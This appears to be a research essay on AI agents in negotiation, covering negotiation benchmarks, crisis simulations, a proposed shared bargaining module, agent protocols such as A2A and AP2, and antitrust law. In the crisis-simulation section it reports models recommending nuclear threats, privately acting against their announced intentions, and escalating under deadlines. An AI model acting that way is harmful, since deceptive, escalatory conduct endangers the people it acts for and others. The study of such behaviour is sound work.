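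All three projects compared their trained models with other language models, and none tested them against explicit rules. The trained models' advantage over such rules is probably large, because GPT-5.4 already beat the fixed rules in TERMS-Bench, and the trained buyer scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4 on the buyer's own test.

### Understanding the other side without using it

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a paper from Salesforce, examines the step between understanding a counterpart and making an offer. Two agents running Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. On the scoring scale, 0 is as bad for an agent as walking away, and 1 is its ideal contract.

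| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller identified the buyer's priorities in its written reasoning, then moved its offers towards them without getting much in return.

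The researchers next tried to fix this with a template that looks a little like a bargaining module. Before each offer, both agents had to state one thing they would give up and one thing they wanted in return. Among informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent. The deals were no more efficient. Their average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract was 0.058 with the template and 0.053 without it.

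This is weak evidence against modules, because the template changed only how the agents presented a trade, and the same learned model still chose the trade. An explicit procedure could choose it by searching the possible contracts. The car's model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories allow only 810 combinations, and a computer could work out the best price and other numerical terms for each. But the search would need both sides' true preferences, and it might improve the deals only slightly because they were already close to efficient.

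Rules that split the gains above each side's fallback have a clear advantage over the weaker learned negotiators, because they raise the price when the seller is in a stronger position. *LLM Rationalis?* describes a house sale in which o4-mini, a small 2025 model, played both sides and did the opposite. In one version, the median price was $226,300 when the seller had a strong fallback and little time pressure, but $235,000 when the seller had a weak fallback and had to sell quickly.

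### Mistakes that a hard limit prevents

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. The underlying study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and others, 2025), set some budgets below the seller's cost, so that the correct response was to walk away. Some buyer agents overspent instead, and some sellers sold at a loss to meet a buyer's low budget.

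The TERMS-Bench results suggest that the strongest models have largely stopped doing this, at least against a simulated counterpart. A forceful opponent can still cause the problem. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of the negotiations where o3 was the buyer and no sensible deal existed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 percent. In the three-buyer market, one untrained model proposed or accepted a price below its cost in 38.3 percent of negotiations.

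A line of code that compares each price with the limit would stop all of these. The reinforcement learning projects used such code themselves while training the buyer, blocking any seller's offer below cost because the buyer would otherwise have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes.

A price limit can't prevent every bad deal. In the consumer research, buyers with generous budgets often overpaid after telling the seller their budget when asked early on. These prices were within the limit, so only a rule about disclosure would have helped. According to Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than they would have with an agent equal to the seller's, and weaker seller agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit.

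A developer can add a price check to an end-to-end negotiator and keep nearly all of its skill, so budget violations are a good reason to impose hard limits but not to hand the whole decision to a standardized bargaining module.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Shopping agents reveal little about how models act when the alternative to a deal is war. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

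The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7. Most of these were threats, which made up 22 percent of GLM's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to advise against any escalation (58 percent) and also the most likely to advise using nuclear weapons (1.9 percent). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

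How often a model repeated its answer is the more useful figure for a bargaining standard. When the options were put in a new random order each time, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A developer whose model behaves like this can't tell other developers what it will do in a crisis. A rule would give the same answer every time, though that answer could be wrong.

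The models in that research answered single questions and faced no opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and privately chose an action that didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. The most they did was reduce the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, though strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Deadlines mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A developer who tests an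 agent only in talks without a deadline could therefore badly misjudge how it behaves under one.

Every game produced a winner, so the models may have treated the exercise as a contest to win, as people often do in war games. The results are a reason to distrust learned models in a crisis. But neither research team gave the models a bargaining module or an agreed rule for settling, so the results are not evidence that a module would have kept the peace.

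### Three costs of letting a rule decide

Price tests measure worse terms better than they measure other losses. In TERMS-Bench, a principal who used the 30 percent rule instead of Claude Opus 4.6 gave up about 31 percent of the available gain to the other side. The rule closed 99.9 percent of possible deals, as many as any model, so the two sides together lost almost nothing. In the cluster dispute, a worse award likewise only moves five hours from one company to the other, while a breakdown destroys 70 hours.

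A second drawback is that a rule may be unable to represent the best deal, which can leave both sides worse off. Suppose half of the cluster's 100 hours fall on weekdays and half at weekends. A values a weekend hour at half a weekday hour, and B values a weekday hour at half a weekend hour. A module that treats all hours alike gives A 55 hours and B 45. If each company gets an even mix of days, these are worth 41.25 to A and 33.75 to B. Giving A every weekday hour and B every weekend hour would be worth 50 to each, but the module would never select that deal because it counts only hours, and A would get five fewer.

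TERMS-Bench can't measure this drawback because its agents negotiate only price. A standard could cover more terms, but only those its designers thought of. Learned agents can at least raise a new term in conversation, although the Salesforce results suggest they may then give it up for little in return.

The last drawback is that an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it by waiting, as the freight engine's carriers could. After nine concessions, the seller following the 30 percent rule has come down from $200 to about $104, so a patient buyer who values the item at $150 gets about $46 of the $50 at stake. The simulated counterparts in TERMS-Bench followed fixed policies and did not know the rule, so its 38.7 percent probably overstates how well it would do when everyone can read it.

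Learned negotiators are also exploitable. The trained Amazon buyer kept 84 percent of the gain on its deals with the seller it had trained against, and o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss. A shared module that calculates the award directly has no schedule of concessions, so an opponent can't get more by waiting for them. The opponent has to change the module's inputs, for example by building up a fallback or making a commitment before the talks.

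### When the cost is worth paying

An agent that bargains constantly should use its learned model to negotiate. A standardized module makes more sense if it runs only in rare, severe conflicts, because the principal then seldom gets worse terms and failure does far more harm than a poor deal.

Suppose each failed negotiation costs the principal *k* times the gain that was available, on top of losing that gain. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to close 0.7 percent of possible deals and the 30 percent rule failed to close 0.1 percent. Their average scores would then be

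$$\text{Claude Opus 4.6: } 0.694-0.007k \qquad\qquad \text{30 percent rule: } 0.387-0.001k$$

In an ordinary sale, a buyer who walks away is no worse off than before, so *k* is zero and the model does much better than the rule. The rule does better once *k* exceeds about 51. A war between powerful AI systems could easily do damage worth more than 51 times what they were disputing.

That figure doesn't justify a module, however, because it rests on about eight failures against one, in negotiations with a program that could not harm anyone. The 10 percent rule failed to close 5.5 percent of possible deals, so it would do worse than the model at any value of *k*. The freight engine also closed fewer deals than the language model it was compared with. Price data therefore don't even establish whether a rule makes breakdowns more or less likely.

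The scoring of price tests also favours agents that take risks. In the five-buyer market, the trained seller beat GPT-5.1 by 0.54 to 0.40 but closed only 70.7 percent of negotiations, compared with 95.1 percent for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 would have scored higher if each failure had carried a penalty of more than about 57 percent of the maximum reward. A developer could add that penalty to the reward and would presumably get a more cautious agent. To train an agent for bargaining that could end in war, the developer would also need a realistic simulation of the threats and early commitments that lead to war, and price tests include neither.

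Using the rule rarely does not reduce the other two drawbacks in the same way. The possible agreements in a dispute over territory, status or survival are harder to list than those in a negotiation over the price of a stroller, so a rule is more likely to miss the best settlement. An opponent with more at stake also has more reason to study the rule. If the trigger often fires by mistake, the agent again gets worse terms in everyday bargaining, and it may also have side effects like those of some surrogate-goal methods.

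A more useful experiment would put the module into a crisis simulation such as Payne's. Some pairs of leaders would share a module that could propose and carry out a settlement, and others would rely on their learned models alone. The researchers would count wars instead of wins, and would train some opponents specifically to beat the module. That would measure how often each kind of agent fails when failure can mean war, and how much an opponent gains from knowing the module's rule.

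## Whether competing developers would adopt a common module

A shared module prevents a clash only if both sides' developers install it, and they may want different rules. Torges treats this choice as a game like Bach or Stravinsky, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The analysis assumes two developers that know about the problem, can solve it technically, and can coordinate with almost no effort or expense.

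Suppose developer 1's customers usually have strong fallbacks, so it wants a "gains rule" that splits only what exceeds each side's fallback. Developer 2 wants an "equal-shares rule" that splits everything in half. Both developers do better using the same rule, whichever it is, than using different ones.

| | Developer 2 installs the gains rule | Developer 2 installs the equal-shares rule |
|---|---|---|
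| **Developer 1 installs the gains rule** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer 1 installs the equal-shares rule** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the developers choose at the same time, the game does not determine which rule they pick. In the mixed equilibrium, each installs its own favourite with probability 3/5. They choose different rules 52 percent of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, which is less than either would get if both installed the other's favourite.

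If developer 1 chooses first and developer 2 can see the choice, developer 2 does best to copy it, because it gets 2 by matching and 0 otherwise. A credible announcement has the same effect as moving first. But each developer wants to be the one that announces, and if both commit to their preferred modules before hearing from the other, the modules won't match.

Choosing a rule again at each release gives the developers more chances to match, but also a reason to hold out. Suppose both use the gains rule, and developer 2 considers switching to equal shares for one release to put pressure on developer 1. Developer 2 loses two points by switching. If developer 1 gives in, developer 2 gains one point in every later release. With ten releases to come, holding out is worthwhile if developer 2 thinks it has more than a 20 percent chance of working.

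Torges expects a close race to resemble simultaneous choice, because each developer fixes its design before seeing the other's. Successive releases resemble repeated choice. Coordination seems nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and its lead might be so large that nobody could fight it anyway.

Torges offers this toy model as a first attempt. It makes the choice all-or-nothing, but developers can agree on some features and leave others open. They could begin with parts that favour nobody, such as the format of an offer, then add a safe Pareto improvement for failed talks, and then try to agree on a fair split.

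### Choosing before anyone knows who gains

Torges argues that developers should agree on a rule early, while they can't tell whom it will favour. If each developer thinks it equally likely to end up on either side of the table above, both rules are worth 2.5 to each of them, so neither has a reason to prefer one. Even if developer 1 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the gains rule will suit it, that rule is worth 2.6 to it and the other is worth 2.4. It would risk losing 2.4 to gain 0.2 if it insisted on its favourite, and developers can usually settle a choice like that by talking.

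Human psychology may also help. People tend to fear losses more than they value gains, and they respond weakly to differences in scale. They may therefore care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a larger share of an enormous prize. Torges expects advanced AI systems to be less prone to these tendencies and therefore to bargain harder.

But developers know more about which rules would favor them than the argument assumes. A developer with far more computing power than its rivals can already guess that its agents will often have the better fallback, and therefore which kind of rule it wants. The case for early agreement is stronger for details whose effects nobody can predict, such as which way to divide in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

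Ignorance also makes it easier to choose badly. Torges quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who wrote in 1989 that negotiators who don't know the best available deals tend to explore options instead of manoeuvring for advantage. They get stuck less often, but they may settle on a deal when another would be better for both sides. Torges expects this ignorance to make catastrophic failures less likely, but notes that under some value systems the lost gains would be a tragedy not worth risking.

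However, a poor rule could also encourage aggression, which would be worse than wasting gains. DiGiovanni and colleagues published their renegotiation program in 2024, and DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that it gives agents little to lose by becoming more aggressive. If developers had immediately adopted the program as a standard, they would have built that incentive into every agent.

Developers could revise the standard, as developers of agent software often do. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass work to one another, had its first stable release in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides to it is now wrong in its details. Engineers had to do some rewriting as a result. Each revision of a bargaining rule would instead reopen the developers' dispute, and by then they would know more about who stands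 to gain. It would be sensible for them to agree early both on the rule and on how to change it.

### Whether developers would keep to it

Once developers share a rule, Torges expects the agreement to largely enforce itself. In the coordination game, a developer that switches rules alone lowers its own payoff from 2 or 3 to 0. A Prisoner's Dilemma needs monitoring because each side gains by cheating. Torges notes that a developer may still agree and then balk when it has to pay for the work, and that new leadership may care less about its predecessor's agreement.

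The argument holds for a developer that openly installs a different rule, but not for one that keeps the module and seeks an advantage outside it. In the earlier example of two AI systems dividing a resource, a system that commits to its demand before bargaining starts gets 60 instead of 50, provided the other's module concedes. Unlike switching to another rule, this tactic gains the most when the other side follows the standard.

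Reputation can deter cheating in ordinary disputes. If a developer gains ten points by cheating but loses two in every later dispute because others stop trusting its module, cheating is worthwhile only if fewer than five disputes remain. But a developer that expects one conflict to decide who controls some crucial resource may think that no disputes will follow it. The agreement is therefore least self-enforcing in the kind of dispute the module is meant for. In those disputes, the standard would have to rely on controls over outside commitments and on modules that sometimes refuse locked-in demands.

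### Routes to a common module

The most direct route to a common module is an agreement between the developers. They would be few and would know one another, so Torges expects most of the effort to go into technical details. They could also agree on things other than code, such as the instructions they give to people who rate an agent's bargaining during training. Shared instructions would be easier to arrange than a shared module, but the agents could still learn different rules from them.

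A standards body such as the IEEE or ISO could give talks between developers some structure. It could also have them negotiate several issues together, so that a developer that concedes on the bargaining rule gets its preference on something else. Torges suggests that researchers could help by identifying a rule with properties appealing enough to make it the obvious candidate.

The history of A2A shows that rivals can share a standard for agents. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM merged its competing protocol into it in August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the protocol has more than 150 backers, including direct competitors. The foundation took over A2A in August 2026. It had 247 member organisations by then (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026),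 and its top-tier members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (DBTA, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*).

A2A's adoption looks a lot like the sequential game, with Google moving first and IBM following. But a message format doesn't decide who gets the better deal. It is also useful immediately, because companies no longer have to build a custom connection for each partner, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains. A module for severe conflicts would help only rarely, and only by preventing harm. A2A is therefore good evidence that rivals can maintain a standard together, but weak evidence that they would accept a rule for dividing what they both want.

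Testing could produce compatibility without any agreement on a rule. If every new system had to pass tests against the existing ones, later developers would adapt to earlier ones. Torges points out that developers might then rush to deploy first. Tournaments between laboratories would provide similar feedback with less reward for deploying early. Developers might also reach compatibility by trial and error, adjusting their agents after each bad encounter. This requires failures that are common and mild enough to learn from, and wars between powerful AI systems would be too rare and destructive for that.

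A third party could instead build a module so good that every developer buys it. Evidence from price negotiations is discouraging, because 12 of the 13 language models in TERMS-Bench beat the best simple rule. A vendor would probably have to sell its module as protection against breakdowns in negotiation, and it would struggle to demonstrate that protection before a serious conflict happened.

Finally, developers could build a single system together. If every relevant developer joined, their separate agents would never need to bargain. Torges prefers this in principle, because the agreement would be harder to back out of and would end the race between the members. But the developers would still have to bargain over what the joint system should pursue, and then run an organisation together. Governments have shared large projects, including CERN and the International Space Station, mostly to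 pool money or expertise. Torges knows of no case where rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem, and thinks they usually prefer conventions and standards. A joint system seems most likely if only a few private developers matter and all of them take the danger seriously.

### What existing agent standards cover

The main protocols for AI agents standardize how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and prove they are authorized to spend money. None specifies how an agent should choose its offers or which agreement two agents should reach.

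According to Ghumare, A2A defines a card describing an agent and how to reach it, a task, a message, and the task's output. The A2A specification uses the word "negotiate" for choosing between text, files and structured data. A2A is built for agents that keep their internal workings hidden, so a bargaining module would need an exception, because each side must be able to inspect the other's module. A2A allows extensions, so an agent's card could in principle include which module the agent runs.

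In January, Handa and Gupta (2026) introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in *Under the Hood* as a common language for shopping agents, businesses and payment providers. Handa's September slides (2026) show Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies involved, alongside Google. UCP's *Universal Commerce* lists its core functions as catalogues, carts, account linking, checkout and orders. In the draft UCP specification, "negotiation" means working out which versions and functions both sides support. Stripe documents a similar checkout protocol, in which an agent shows the customer the total and the options, passes on the customer's selections and sends a payment token for that amount.

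The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to controlling a bargain. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent acting alone makes a purchase.

1. The user signs a set of constraints on what the agent may buy and pay for.
2. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs its exact contents.
3. The agent signs its approval and sends this along with the user's signed constraints.
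4. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the constraints before completing it.

Ordinary code has to check the price against the user's limit, even where a language model handles the rest. If the user sets a limit of 150 dollars, this check works much like the hard price limits that keep a learned negotiator from overspending. It doesn't help a buyer whose agent pays 149 dollars to a seller who would have accepted 110.

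AP2's signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve one. It also doesn't cover one shopping agent handing its authority to another, which is one way around a bargaining module. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for login standards. In April, the alliance announced that it would build on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, its groups are working on authentication, delegated authority and payments.

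US government work has a similar focus. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), NIST promises support for industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement doesn't mention bargaining or conflict between agents.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) describes a protocol for contested transactions between agents. Code settles disputes that can be resolved from the signed records, and arbitrators whom the principals accepted in advance settle disputes over whether the work met its agreed criteria. Like a bargaining module, the protocol fixes the procedure before anyone knows what the dispute will be. But an arbitrator needs an existing deal to interpret, and two agents that want the same resource may never have made one. Stone, of a company called SwarmSync.AI, wrote the protocol as an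 individual draft, and the IETF, the internet's main standards organisation, has not adopted it.

Agents Unleashed's *Where Agents Make the Deal* argues that AP2 proves an agent's authority to buy but not how the deal was reached. It proposes a protocol with structured offers, limits on rounds and time, and standard codes for outcomes such as a deal, a walkout or a handover to a human. In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's terms, this is a protocol without a strategy, so two agents could follow it perfectly and still make incompatible demands until the last round and fail to reach a deal. The proposal appears in an essay by people launching an advisory business, and the essay includes no implementation or test.

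| | What it fixes | What it leaves to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Identity, messages, tasks | Any bargaining |
| UCP | Shopping functions, shared versions | How to bargain over the terms |
| AP2 | Proof of authority to buy and pay | How the price came about, how to resolve disputes |
| Stone's draft | Arbitration of contested transactions | Reaching a deal in the first place |
| Agents Unleashed's proposal | Order and format of offers, ways to end | Which offers to make or accept |

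### Competition law

Torges left open how much competition law would limit coordination between developers. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The cases closest to a common bargaining module concern competitors that use the same pricing software.

In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, over its use of their private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The hotels had separately licensed the same pricing software, but it did not pool their confidential data and they were free to reject its recommendations.

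California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law bars anyone from using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the terms the method recommends. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords.

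A module that settles a dispute between a buyer and a seller using only their own figures looks fairly safe under these rules. The risk grows if competing freight brokers all use it to bargain with the same carriers, especially if it learns from their pooled data. The risk is greatest when the parties are rivals. If two sellers want the same customers, a module might give 55 percent of them to one and 45 percent to the other. Both sellers would prefer this to a price war, but US courts treat such a division of customers as illegal in itself, so a lawful module would have to exclude some agreements that the parties strongly favor.

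The hotels' freedom to ignore the software helped their case in *Gibson*, but a bargaining module works only if the agent has to follow it.

Even discussing a standard could be legally risky for competing developers. A bargaining standard would restrict competition less than an agreement to slow AI development, since each developer could keep building what it liked. Developers' lawyers would probably still prefer an open standards body to private meetings. A 2004 federal law gives such bodies some protection from antitrust damages, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them.

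### One flaw in every agent

Agents that run the same module share its flaws. Suppose ten developers each write their own module, and each module independently has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that lets an opponent take everything. There is a 40 percent chance that at least one module is flawed, but almost no chance that all ten are. If the developers share one module, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten agents are flawed. The average number of flawed agents is the same in both cases, but sharing a module is worse if the damage grows faster than the number of flawed agents, for example because no sound agent is left to contain it.

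A shared module also gives attackers more reason to look for a flaw, since whatever they find works against everyone who uses it. But it should also get much more scrutiny than ten private ones, so its chance of a flaw may be well below 5 percent. And ten different modules could clash with one another even if none had a flaw.

Machine-checked proofs would remove many coding errors, such as one that could let a "not a number" value pass a price limit check. They wouldn't help with a bad specification, because every copy would provably follow the same bad rule. Developers could also compare the results of several independently written versions of the code, but this too would catch only coding errors.

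Fixing a flaw in the module is harder than in ordinary software because both sides have to update together. If A has the new version and B has the old one, they may calculate different awards and lose the 70 cluster hours. A2A handles a similar problem by letting an agent offer several versions at once, and it treats a request with no version number as coming from an old version. A bargaining module that did the same would let an opponent claim to have only the old version and then exploit its flaw. AP2 instead requires versions to match exactly, which would prevent this but leave agents with different versions without a shared rule.

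Developers could set a date for everyone to drop the old version, but disputes already under way would still cause trouble. Stone's draft lets a principal replace its arbitration terms at any time, but not for transactions that have already begun. The same restriction in a bargaining standard would stop a party from changing the terms once it saw that it was losing, but it would also keep a known flaw in force until the dispute ended.
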